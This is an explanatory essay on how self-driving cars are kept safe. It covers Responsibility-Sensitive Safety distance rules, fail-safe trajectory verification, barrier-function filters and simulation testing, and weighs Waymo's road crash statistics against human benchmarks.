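Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a well-known set of such limits. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance technology company, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their target was at most one death per billion hours of driving. Demonstrating that by test drives would take about 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

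"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" turns the legal duty of care into five rules. A car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must be careful where visibility is limited, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum distance. Suppose one car follows another at speed *v<sub>r</sub>*, and the leader's speed is *v<sub>f</sub>*. In the worst case that RSS considers, the leader suddenly brakes at a rate *b*<sub>max</sub>. The follower accelerates at *a*<sub>max</sub> throughout its response time ρ and then brakes at only *b*<sub>min</sub>. The gap must be at least

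$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\max})^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

where the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, or about 45 mph. The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The leader brakes at 8 m/s² or less. The follower covers at most 10.25 metres while responding and 55.1 metres while braking. The leader covers at least 25 metres before it stops, so the minimum safe gap is about 40 metres.

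Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers.

| Changed assumption | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| Follower brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22 m |
| Leader brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| Follower takes 0.8 s to respond | 50 m |
| Leader can stop instantly | 65 m |

The proof is valid for every row, but its guarantee holds only if the chosen parameters hold on the road. With the 22-metre gap, a lane of 5-metre cars at this speed could carry about 2,700 cars an hour instead of 1,600. But that gap is safe only if every follower can brake at 6 m/s². If a slippery road allows only 4 m/s², the follower could hit the stopped leader at about 27 mph.

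Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set the parameters, with different values for wet or icy roads. *SafeCast* (2025), which predicts how other road users will move, estimates their braking and acceleration limits from their recent movements. This may reduce needless caution, but a driver who has braked gently for the past minute can still brake hard.

### The proper response

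Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is below the minimum, and it then requires a "proper response". In the example, the follower may accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² for the first half-second, and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. If it is already stationary, it must not move off while the situation is dangerous.

The proof is by induction. The cars can't collide unless the gap first becomes unsafe. At the moment it does, the follower still has just enough room to prevent a collision with the proper response. The response ends with either a safe gap or a stationary follower, and the same argument then applies to whatever happens next. The follower never hits the leader, provided the leader doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed.

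RSS also handles several road users without the shortcut that ACAS X needs for several intruders. On a single-lane road, it calculates the car's maximum allowed acceleration with respect to each other vehicle, and the car obeys the lowest of these limits. This works because a proper response never requires a car to speed up. If RSS required the car to accelerate away from a tailgater, that could conflict with the requirement to brake for the vehicle in front. Accelerating might occasionally be the best response, but leaving it out of the requirements keeps them consistent and easy to check.

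The minimum sideways gap has a similar formula. A situation is dangerous only if both the sideways gap and the gap along the road are too small, and the proper response depends on which became unsafe last. A car that drifts towards another car beside it must stop drifting, while a car that gets too close from behind must brake.

*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts these rules to cars that run some driving functions on outside computers. Any delay this adds would increase the minimum gap. In the following example, another 0.1 seconds of response time adds about 3 metres.

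Under RSS, a car without priority at a junction is safe if it can respond and stop before it enters the other road user's path. With the same parameters, a car at 10 mph needs 6.2 metres to respond and stop. If the car at the York junction has to stop before the point where it turns, it reaches that limit after about 2.6 seconds and must be braking by 3.1 seconds, close to the scenario's deadline of 3 seconds. Until then, RSS allows the car either to slow down or to continue towards the junction, and doesn't rank the two options.

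### Keeping an escape ready

In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff check a whole trajectory while the car is driving. Their method repeats five steps.

1. A planner, which may be a neural network, proposes a trajectory based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The verifier calculates every place that each of them could legally occupy at each moment. These are their legal reachable sets.
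3. It finds the last point on the proposed trajectory from which the car can still provably avoid all of those places.
4. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory. This brakes if braking is enough and otherwise swerves into an adjacent lane, and it ends in a state where the car can remain safe, such as standing still in a suitable place.
5. If it finds such a trajectory, the car may follow the planner's proposal up to that point. If not, the car keeps to its previous verified plan, including the fail-safe ending.

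The car starts from a standstill, where staying put is its fail-safe plan. In each later cycle, it either receives a new verified plan or keeps the old one, which the verifier has already checked through to its end. By induction, it always has a safe plan.

This removes much of the difficulty with deadlines. If a check takes too long, the car can treat it as failed and keep the old plan. A slow computer then makes the car fall back on the old plan more often but doesn't invalidate the proof.

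A swerve can often start later than braking, which gives the planner more freedom. With the limits that Pek and Althoff used, a car travelling at 12.5 m/s must start braking about 23 metres from a stationary obstacle but can start to swerve at about 15 metres, 0.6 seconds later. To swerve, though, the car needs an adjacent lane that lies outside every other road user's reachable set.

They ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series, and the car remained safe in all of them. In one, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and made the car weave from side to side. The verifier let the car reach about 10 m/s and then stopped it just in front of a foam car. In other tests, the car swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a simulated vehicle that had cut in, and into the next lane to avoid a foam pedestrian.

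In those three tests, verification took between 13 and 26 milliseconds on a processor slowed to 1.2 GHz. In recorded traffic, prediction and fail-safe planning together took about 36 milliseconds on average. That average is fast enough for a planner that runs 20 times a second, but it doesn't guarantee that every cycle will finish in time.

In the experiments, a real car followed the fail-safe trajectories, but only in simple traffic. To find out how often the verifier would intervene in dense traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded four human-driven trips on a 17 km route near Munich and analysed them afterwards. On the trip with the most interventions, the verifier rejected 101 of 6,157 proposed trajectories, or 1.64%.

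| Reason for rejection | Number | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly in the lane | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the model | 33 | No |
| Solver failed although the situation was safe | 14 | No |
| Another vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | No |

Slightly more than half of the rejections were therefore false alarms. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Pek and Althoff conclude that the method isn't overly cautious. Most of the false alarms seem fixable by adding right-of-way rules to the model. Still, 54 false alarms on a trip of about 23 minutes is a lot, even if many were consecutive checks of the same situation. Uber suppressed braking in its test cars to avoid false alarms of this sort.

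*SanDRA* (2025) applies the same approach to decisions made by a language model. It checks a sequence of possible actions against reachable sets and traffic rules, and returns the first one it can verify. It calculates fail-safe solutions in parallel. A later action might have been better, but the safety guarantee doesn't depend on finding it.

### Changing the action as little as possible

A safety filter can also correct a planner's action instead of rejecting the whole trajectory. One common design uses a control barrier function, which is related to the barrier certificates that prove a finished controller safe. It is a function *h* of the car's state that is zero or higher in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. An action is acceptable if

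$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The function may fall, but it has to fall more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle *s* metres away and can brake at 7 m/s². Let *h* be the distance that would be left over if it braked fully now, which is *s* − *v*²/14. The rule then limits the car's acceleration *a* to

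$$a \le 7\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

| Distance | Left over after full braking | Limit with α = 1 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 12.9 m | Accelerate at up to 2 m/s² |
| 17.1 m | 10 m | Don't accelerate |
| 12 m | 4.9 m | Brake at 3.6 m/s² or more |
| 7.1 m | 0 m | Brake at 7 m/s² |

The filter then chooses the acceptable action closest to the proposal. At 12 metres, it raises proposed braking of 2 m/s² to 3.6 m/s² and leaves proposed braking of 5 m/s² unchanged. If the designer set α to 3, the car could still accelerate at that distance but would have to brake harder later. The closest acceptable action isn't necessarily the best one. If the planner proposes a slightly unsafe overtaking manoeuvre, the filter may turn it into a hesitant version of it when staying behind would be better.

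A shield does a similar job for a planner that chooses from a short list of actions. Engineers use a model to calculate the states from which the car can remain safe, and the shield removes any action that could take the car out of those states. Once the motorbike comes into view at the York junction, a shield might remove "accelerate" and leave only "stop". If several actions remain, the planner chooses among them.

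A predictive safety filter searches for a short plan each time the planner proposes an action *u*<sub>proposed</sub>. It solves

$$\min_{u_0,\ldots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0-u_{\text{proposed}}\rVert^2$$

on the condition that the plan keeps the car in safe states and ends in one where it can remain safe. The car carries out only the first action, *u*<sub>0</sub>, and then the filter searches again. If it finds no new plan, the car continues with the old one, much as it does in the method of Pek and Althoff. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (2025) uses this kind of filter with a planner for a drifting vehicle. Its researchers knew of no earlier use of one within a motion planner trained by reinforcement learning.

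### Results with learned planners

Filters can also help in training. In simulations reported in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), driving policies trained on other maps collided on new ones. The researchers trained them further with a barrier-function filter in place and penalised them whenever it intervened. After this training, the filter had to change 6.1% of their actions, down from 13.7%.

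The policies also became safe without the filter. The cars hadn't just learned to stop, since traffic flow rose from 0.86 to 1.02 vehicles a second. This is encouraging because a common worry is that a planner will keep choosing actions that the filter must override. But the researchers tested each policy on the same map it was trained on, so the result doesn't show that it would be safe without a filter on another map.

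A learned safety filter needs its own proof, because it can fail just as a learned planner can. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports a test of a filter that used a neural network as its barrier function and overrode the controller when a situation looked unsafe. Only 46.4% of 1,000 simulated runs remained safe. The researchers' own method formally certified that every run from the same set of starting states would be safe. They tested simple vehicle and drone models rather than cars in traffic.

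*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) adjusts the filter according to the policy's confidence. This might reduce needless interventions. But a network can be confident and wrong, and a driver assistance engineer would probably want the filter to be strictest in those cases.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes another kind of monitor, which checks whether a driving model's trajectory matches the manoeuvre described in its written reasoning. This could catch a car accelerating after the model's reasoning described giving way. But a trajectory can match its description and still lead to a collision, so this check can only supplement a safety limit.

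A planner with a low collision rate in tests may still need a filter. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey, argues that such rates can't show whether a planner will stay safe in rare or adversarial situations. It recommends combining learned planners with formal mechanisms such as barrier functions and reachable sets.

### Several planners and one verifier

If the verifier rejects one planner's proposal, another may have a better option than an emergency stop. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) organises this choice with an arbitration graph, a hierarchy of components that each handle one kind of behaviour. For driving, these behaviours might include following the lane, changing lanes and parking.

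Each component first indicates whether its behaviour suits the current situation. An arbitrator ranks the suitable components, for instance by priority or cost, then requests a command from the highest-ranked one and passes it to the verifier. If the command fails verification, the arbitrator tries the next component. The car carries out the first command that passes.

The designer can add several layers of fallback. A conservative conventional planner might back up a learned planner, and a component that continues the last command might back up both. This lets the car lose performance gradually instead of making an emergency stop after every software error. Spieker and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. A bug prevents the character from moving towards the last dots, and the first fallback, a random move, would run into a wall. The verifier rejects that move, so the character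 stays where it is.

Staying in place is the last resort, and it doesn't have to pass verification, because the system must always have some command to carry out. In driving, the last resort is an emergency stop, which is usually sensible but could be the worst option available on a railway crossing or just after a blind bend. The driving version therefore also plans fail-safe trajectories that account for the worst-case movements of other vehicles. Spieker and colleagues report that their approach significantly reduced accident risk in simulation.

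Arbitration comes closer to a "best response" than a simple filter does, because the car carries out the highest-ranked option that passes the safety check. Jeannin and colleagues proposed a similar approach for ACAS X, choosing the best advisory from the provably safe ones. But the chosen option is only the best of those that someone included and ranked.

### Missed objects and unlawful drivers

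All of these guarantees depend on the car perceiving the road correctly. Pek and Althoff, for instance, assume that the sensors detect obstacles as soon as they come into view, so their verifier can't account for a motorbike that the sensors miss.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that, in robot manipulation, filters given the true positions of obstacles enforced safety more reliably than filters that worked from images. With images, collision rates remained high on two of the tasks. Driving is a different setting, but a driving filter depends on perception in the same way.

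Engineers can allow for errors in estimated position by enlarging the space around each object. This protects a pedestrian whose estimated position is off by half a metre, but not one the system hasn't detected. For missed objects, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent subsystems should detect everything. They argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the sensing, instead of a billion hours. Their argument, like the hazard checks of Baruah and colleagues, relies on failures being independent.

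Hidden road users need separate treatment. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) extends the induction over fail-safe trajectories to places the car can't see. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that assuming the worst about every hidden place would make normal driving impossible. Someone therefore has to decide what might reasonably be there.

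The guarantees also assume that other people mostly follow the rules. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS because its common-sense assumptions may not hold on real roads, but their own proof covers only legal behaviour. Their prediction can adjust once a road user visibly breaks the rules, but the vehicle may still have no escape from a sudden violation.

RSS guarantees only that the car won't cause an accident, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can't prevent one of them from hitting it. If a car had to be safe whatever other drivers did, it could never drive on the road. RSS also requires the car to make up for other people's mistakes where it can.

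"Safe" here can mean "not at fault". Suppose a pedestrian steps out against a red light when a car is already too close to stop. Under RSS, the car isn't responsible for the collision and may approach the crossing at normal speed. Most people drive this way, and traffic would barely move otherwise. On a residential street, RSS gives pedestrians priority and requires more care. Somebody still has to decide which rule applies outside a school during the morning drop-off, and therefore whether 17 mph was a reasonable speed in Santa Monica.

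### Too cautious, or unable to swerve

A car can be too cautious even if its assumptions are right. In the RSS example, the rule requires a gap of 40 metres, but 10 would be enough if both cars could brake at 8 m/s² and the follower didn't accelerate while responding. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous scenarios for testing, calls the RSS distances intentionally conservative and derives a version closer to the physical limits. That version is more useful for tests because it identifies crashes that a better driver could have avoided. On the road, the larger gap protects against cars whose brakes or drivers are worse than expected.

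Making the fallback more comfortable can also make the car more cautious. From 20 m/s, a fallback that brakes at 8 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds to stop the car, while one that brakes at 4 m/s² takes 5 seconds. With the gentler fallback, the verifier has to predict other road users over a longer period, so their reachable sets grow and it rejects more proposals. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* describes this trade-off and uses 4 m/s² as a compromise. A designer could choose a harsher fallback that the car needs less often, which seems reasonable if the false-alarm rate is low.

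A filter can also block the best response in an emergency. In the brake-or-swerve example, if the severe collision has a harm of 10, the expected harm is 0.5 for swerving and 1 for braking. But a filter that must rule out every severe collision will forbid the swerve and so raise the expected harm by 0.5.

RSS requires an evasive manoeuvre only if it is "legal", meaning that it respects the proper response to every other road user. The manoeuvre must also stay within the sideways acceleration limit that RSS uses to calculate safe gaps between cars. If that limit is 1 m/s², moving 3.5 metres into the next lane takes at least 2.6 seconds, which is often too late. Raising the limit to 4 m/s² cuts the time to 1.3 seconds, but the safe gaps would then have to allow for neighbouring cars swerving that hard. With a half-second response and sideways braking at 4 m/s², two cars driving side by side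 would need a gap of more than 2 metres, which ordinary lanes often don't provide.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend the restriction because it keeps a vehicle from causing one accident while trying to avoid another. That reason is strong when the person in the next lane had nothing to do with the danger, but weaker when a small risk to that person would prevent a serious injury to someone else. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out a related problem: RSS can assign responsibility badly when a vehicle departs from its proper response and other road users benefit. Engineers could allow exceptions when the expected benefit exceeds a threshold, but the filter would then need the cost function and reliable probabilities that it was meant to avoid needing.

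### When no option is safe

Suppose another vehicle suddenly blocks the road 5 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s. The barrier-function rule with α = 1 requires braking at 8.5 m/s², but the car can brake at only 7 m/s². No available action satisfies the rule, so the filter cannot select one unless its designer has specified a fallback.

Engineers often let the filter break its limit at a high penalty. In this case, it would brake as hard as possible, reducing the impact speed to about 12 mph. When the car can only brake, hard braking is clearly the right response, and no one needs to compare different kinds of collision.

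If the car can also steer, it may have to choose between two collisions, as in the nuTonomy experiment. A safety check would reject both paths without determining which is worse.

A filter can make such choices rarer, because a car that keeps a verified escape faces them only if one of the filter's assumptions fails. If one does, the UN's duty to aim to mitigate the collision's severity applies, and the designer still needs a cost function or a ranking.

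## What can simulation and road evidence show about the quality of responses?

Simulation can show that a better response was available, at least in the simulated world, but neither simulation nor road data can show that a response was the best one. Most published evidence instead measures how often a car's responses end badly.

### Replaying the hazard

To score a response, engineers recreate the hazard in a simulator, run the car's action and some alternatives, and calculate the cost of each. If an alternative *a*′ costs less than the car's action *a*, the difference is a lower limit on the suboptimality gap:

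$$G(a) \ge J(a) - J(a')$$

Suppose a van stops across the road 18 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. The car brakes at 6 m/s² and hits the van at 3 m/s. In a simulated replay, braking at 7 m/s² stops the car about 2 metres short of the van. The car's actual response was therefore worse than the best available one by at least the harm of the collision, minus the small harm of braking harder. We can establish this without knowing the best response, which might have been to swerve.

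Failing to find a better action does not prove that the chosen one was best. An engineer who compared braking at 6 m/s² only with gentler braking would conclude that 6 m/s² was the best choice, even if harder braking would have been better. A wider search can also miss a better action. Suppose the only escape requires a steering angle in a band covering one-thirtieth of the available range and a start time in a window covering one-twentieth of the available time. About one random attempt in 600 would succeed, so a search of 1,000 attempts would have a 19% chance of missing the escape.

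The simulator can also create false gaps and hide real ones. Recorded traffic doesn't react, so if the replayed car brakes earlier than the real one did, the car behind may drive into it. Simulated drivers can react, but then the score depends on a model of how people drive. Engineers who judge the car on a replay of what happened are also using hindsight. To judge it by the information it had, they have to run each action through many possible futures. At the York junction, only some of those futures would contain a hidden motorbike.

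Engineers can sometimes show that a decision was not optimal without searching for a better one. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) presents a method for robots and other agents that plan tasks. It runs related versions of a problem and checks whether the costs are consistent with optimal decisions. A similar check for driving could remove a parked van from a scene and compare the car's costs before and after. Suppose the cost rises from 5 to 7. If removing the van changes nothing else, the car could have repeated its earlier manoeuvre at a cost of 5, so its response in the emptier scene was at least 2 worse than the best one. A car that always stops would pass this check, so passing doesn't show that a decision was optimal.

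### Choosing which hazards to test

Falsification means searching for scenarios in which a system fails. In Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), the researcher Anthony Corso thinks finding failures is too easy on city streets, because there will always be some freak situation that causes a crash. Testers therefore also look for the most likely failures, or estimate the probability of failure. Only two of the nine available tools that Corso and colleagues surveyed did more than falsification.

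A crash found this way may not result from a bad response. If a pedestrian steps out 2 metres ahead of a car doing 30 mph, no action can avoid the collision. To find bad responses, testers could score each scenario by how much worse the car's response was than the best alternative they can find, and search for the highest score. Unavoidable crashes would then score close to zero, while an avoidable one would score highly.

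Falsification finds failures but doesn't measure how common they are. Importance sampling does both by making rare hazards frequent in the simulator and correcting for this afterwards. Each failure in scenario *x* counts with the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)}$$

where π is the scenario's probability on the road and *q* is its probability in the test.

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in every 10,000 times a car passes one. Testers run 10,000 simulations and make the child run out in half of them, so they weight each bad response by 0.0001 divided by 0.5, or 1/5,000. If the car responds badly 50 times, the weighted total is 50/5,000, or 0.01. Dividing that by the 10,000 simulations gives an estimated rate of one bad response per million vans passed. Without importance sampling, the testers would need about 50 million simulations to see as many bad responses.

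The estimate depends on π being accurate. If children actually run out once in every 1,000 passes, the true rate is ten times higher than estimated, and running more simulations will not reveal the mistake. The method also ignores failures in scenarios that the testers left out.

### Ten thousand trials without a failure

If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit that testers can claim with 95% confidence:

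$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 10,000 trials, the limit is about 0.03%, or one failure in 3,300 hazards. A fleet that met 1,000 such hazards a day could still fail about twice a week.

That limit, like the statistical certificates for learned controllers, applies only to the distribution of scenarios that the testers sampled, so 10,000 trials on dry roads show nothing about ice. The trials must also be independent. If testers create 10,000 scenarios by making 100 slight variations of each of 100 recordings, they may have little more evidence than 100 trials would provide, for which the limit is about 3%. If engineers fix each failure and repeat the same tests until the car passes, they need new scenarios before they can use the formula.

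The definition of failure matters too. If "failure" means a crash, 10,000 successes are little evidence that the car chose well. If it means that a search found a response better than the car's by more than some tolerance, the formula gives an upper limit on how often that search would find one. A weak search could find few better responses even if the car often chose badly.

### Steering around a truck

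*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) compares two responses in 1,880 simulations of a truck pulling out at a T-junction and blocking the road in front of a car. The car either brakes in a straight line or uses a planner that can steer around the truck, if necessary in a controlled skid. The planner builds a random tree of possible paths and looks for one that avoids the collision.

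The main comparison comes from 1,165 of these simulations, all on a high-friction road, with different car speeds and times to collision.

| Measure | Braking only | Steering strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 45% | 81% |
| Mean impact speed | 18.9 km/h | 9.0 to 9.3 km/h |
| Success with 0.7 s or less to collision | 15% | 26–27% |
| Success with more than 1.3 s to collision | 87% | 100% |

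Braking had a suboptimality gap in every case where steering avoided the truck and braking didn't. This is useful evidence against using reference drivers that can only brake. But 81% is a share of simulated cases, and the share in real emergencies could differ. Steering would fail most of the time if most real trucks pulled out less than 0.7 seconds ahead of the car.

It is also unclear whether the average collision speeds count avoided collisions as 0 km/h. If they do, the remaining collisions had a mean speed of about 34 km/h with braking and 47 km/h with steering, so steering would have eliminated the milder collisions and left the worst.

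The braking baseline seems weak. Arab and colleagues give *v*/(2μ*g*) as the shortest time to collision from which a car can stop, where μ is the road's friction. At 60 km/h on a dry road, that is 0.85 seconds. They ran 306 simulations at 57 to 72 km/h, and at least 120 must have allowed enough time to stop, given the spacing of the times they tested. Yet braking succeeded in at most 18% of the 306, or about 55. The simulated car must have braked later or less hard than the formula assumes, so better braking might have achieved part of the improvement.

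Even a strong braking baseline wouldn't be the best possible response. In nearly a fifth of the cases, the planner found no way to avoid the truck. The researchers confirmed that braking could not have stopped the car in time in the cases they classed as impossible to mitigate, but the random tree may have missed a path around the truck. The work is a preprint under review at a journal.

### How the researchers ranked losses

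When a car can't avoid every collision, comparing responses requires a ranking of losses. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (Arab, Khaleghi and colleagues, 2024) uses seven levels. From lowest to highest, they are damage to objects outside the car, major economic loss, serious damage to infrastructure, minor injuries, severe injuries, causing a death indirectly and causing one directly.

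The 2026 study also uses seven levels but defines them differently. It starts with customer dissatisfaction and puts all injuries on one level, so a bruise ranks the same as a broken spine. It also drops the distinction between direct and indirect deaths, which matters if, for example, a car swerves and forces another driver into a wall.

Both studies then do arithmetic with the levels. In the 2026 study, steering reduced the loss by an average of 4.7 levels and braking by 3.3. These averages treat all steps as equal, so reducing the loss from a death to an injury counts the same as reducing it from a damaged fence to an unhappy customer. The levels rank losses but don't measure how much worse one is than another, and the brake-or-swerve example shows that this difference can determine which action is best.

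In one case from the 2024 analysis, scooter riders veer into a car's path. The car crosses a double solid line to avoid them, forces an oncoming vehicle to change course, and drives on the wrong side of the road for 39 seconds. The researchers present this as minimising harm, because the riders were more vulnerable than anyone in the other vehicle. The swerve may well have been right, but they compare it only with staying in lane. They don't compare it with braking harder or with returning to the correct side sooner, although 39 seconds left plenty of time to reassess.

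### One hundred per cent of what?

Arab and colleagues report that their tests covered 100% of the hazards, the unsafe actions and the parameter space. They say they achieved the first two "by construction". Their method generates tests from a list of hazards and unsafe actions, so the tests cover everything on the list, but a hazard missing from the list doesn't reduce the coverage score.

The parameter figure means that the study simulated every feasible combination on a grid of 43 speeds and 46 times to collision. The truck always moved at 10 km/h. None of the varied parameters describes a cyclist or an oncoming car in the space the car steers into, so the grid leaves out the main danger of swerving. The percentage also doesn't depend on how fine the grid is. The study's coarse grid of 25 simulations could also be called fully covered, but it put the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable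 collisions in the wrong place by up to half a second.

Their framework's formula requires 738 tests per cell to estimate the success rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, or about 860,000 tests for all 1,165 cells. The study ran one simulation per cell, which is enough to map where steering helps but not to measure how reliably a randomised planner succeeds in each cell.

*Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at York, takes a different approach to coverage that makes the gaps easier to see. It describes a vehicle that patrols a warehouse. Each situation is defined by whether the vehicle is passing through a door and whether an obstacle, a person or another robot is nearby. These four yes-or-no questions give 16 situations. The researchers use test data to estimate how often each situation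 leads to another or to a failure, and then a program called a model checker calculates the risk over several steps.

In their example, a vehicle with nothing nearby has a 1% chance of failing at each step. If that chance stayed constant, the risk of failure over ten steps would be a little under 10%. The model checker calculates a risk of 20% because the vehicle may move into more dangerous situations. The risk is 44% when another robot is nearby at the start. These figures illustrate the method and don't describe a product on sale.

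The model covers only 12 of the 16 situations. The other four all combine a door with an obstacle, and Proma and colleagues leave them out, assuming that testers never observed them. Yet a blocked doorway seems an obvious hazard, and one of their safety requirements is specifically about doorways. Their calculations are exact for the model but don't cover this hazard. A reader can see which four of the 16 situations are missing, but a road with 20 such questions would have about a million to check.

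A high risk of failure doesn't mean that the vehicle chose badly, since every option may be dangerous. To show whether it did, the model would have to include the vehicle's alternative actions and their consequences. A model checker could then calculate the lowest achievable risk and compare it with the risk of what the vehicle chose.

### Complete drives in simulation

Closed-loop tests show whether a car recovers from its own mistakes. Bench2Drive, a 2024 benchmark, runs learned planners through 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, each with a hazard or difficult manoeuvre. UniAD and VAD, the two slower networks in the timing comparison above, completed about 16% and 15% of the routes without an infraction. In 2025 a newer planner, SimLingo, completed about 67%. Progress has been rapid, but the benchmark only checks each drive against a list of infractions, so a planner can pass a route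 even if a better response was available.

*TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that aims to reproduce ordinary traffic, including its rare dangerous events, so that testers can estimate a crash rate. Its developers tested the largely handwritten planning software from Autoware, an open-source driving system, and gave it perfect information about surrounding objects and traffic lights. In about 6,000 simulated episodes, the software crashed once every 240 miles on average. The paper compares this with one crash per 540,000 miles for human drivers, a rate more than 2,000 times lower.

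The developers treat the result as evidence that their simulator works, but it could also mean that the simulated traffic is more dangerous than real traffic. The human figure is not from the same simulator, so the comparison can't show whether the planner is poor or the simulated conditions are harsh. Running a model of a competent driver through the same episodes would help distinguish these explanations. Replaying each crash with other actions would show how many the planner could have avoided.

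### Crash rates on the road

Evidence from real roads doesn't depend on how realistic a simulator is. The best comes from Waymo, partly because other companies publish less. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It compares Waymo's crash rates with human rates based on police reports and state mileage data. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the main results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison based on insurance claims. Waymo also updates its own figures, and the newsletter EVwire reported those for the period up to March 2026.

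| Evidence | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper | 56.7 million | Human drivers, from police and mileage data | 85% for serious injuries, 96% for intersection crashes, 92% for pedestrian crashes |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | All insured drivers | 88% for property damage, 92% for bodily injury |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Drivers of the newest cars | 86% for property damage, 90% for bodily injury |
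| Waymo's update | 220 million | Waymo's human benchmark | 94% for serious injuries or worse, 82% for all injuries |

These reductions are large and appear in independent kinds of data. The comparison with newer cars shows that modern brakes and driver assistance don't explain the difference.

A common objection is that companies and police count crashes differently. Companies have to report even minor scrapes to the American regulator, while human drivers often don't tell the police about theirs. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, tried to correct for this in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Researchers reviewed 736 crashes involving automated cars and judged that only 22% were serious enough for a police report. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had travelled about 50 million miles. The researchers could not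 calculate a rate for Cruise, Zoox or any other company because only Waymo's mileage was available.

How safe a self-driving system looks depends on the human benchmark it is compared with. Waymo reports a human rate of serious-injury crashes of 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. A company that drove mostly in Phoenix but compared itself with the San Francisco rate would look nearly four times better than it should. The benchmarks also include drunk and distracted drivers, so they are easier to beat than a competent and careful driver.

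The most serious crashes are still rare enough to leave some uncertainty. Waymo says its cars had 45 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94%, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 48. With only 3 crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, even if the benchmark is exactly right. Deaths are even rarer. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so 220 million miles at that rate would produce fewer than three.

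*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, so it doesn't need mileage data. It covers every company that reports crashes to the regulator, but it can't show which company crashes less. If all crashes fall by 80% and intersection crashes fall by 96%, intersections' share drops to a fifth of what it was. A crash type that falls by only 60% doubles its share, even though the car has become safer in that respect too.

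### Why a low rate doesn't show good responses

A crash rate combines how often a car meets hazards with how well it responds to them:

$$\frac{\text{crashes}}{\text{mile}} = \frac{\text{hazards}}{\text{mile}} \times \frac{\text{crashes}}{\text{hazard}}$$

Suppose one fleet meets a hazard every 100 miles and crashes in one of every 1,000 hazards. Another drives more defensively, meets a hazard every 1,000 miles and crashes in one of every 100. Both fleets crash once every 100,000 miles, although the second is ten times as likely to crash when it meets a hazard. Avoiding hazards is a good way to be safe, but the second fleet's low crash rate is no evidence that it responds well to the hazards it does meet.

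Also, most bad responses don't cause a crash. In the second fleet, 99 hazards out of 100 end without one, and some of those may have been lucky escapes. A crash count doesn't distinguish a near miss from a smooth stop. Even if every crash was unavoidable, the car could have responded badly to hundreds of hazards that ended safely.

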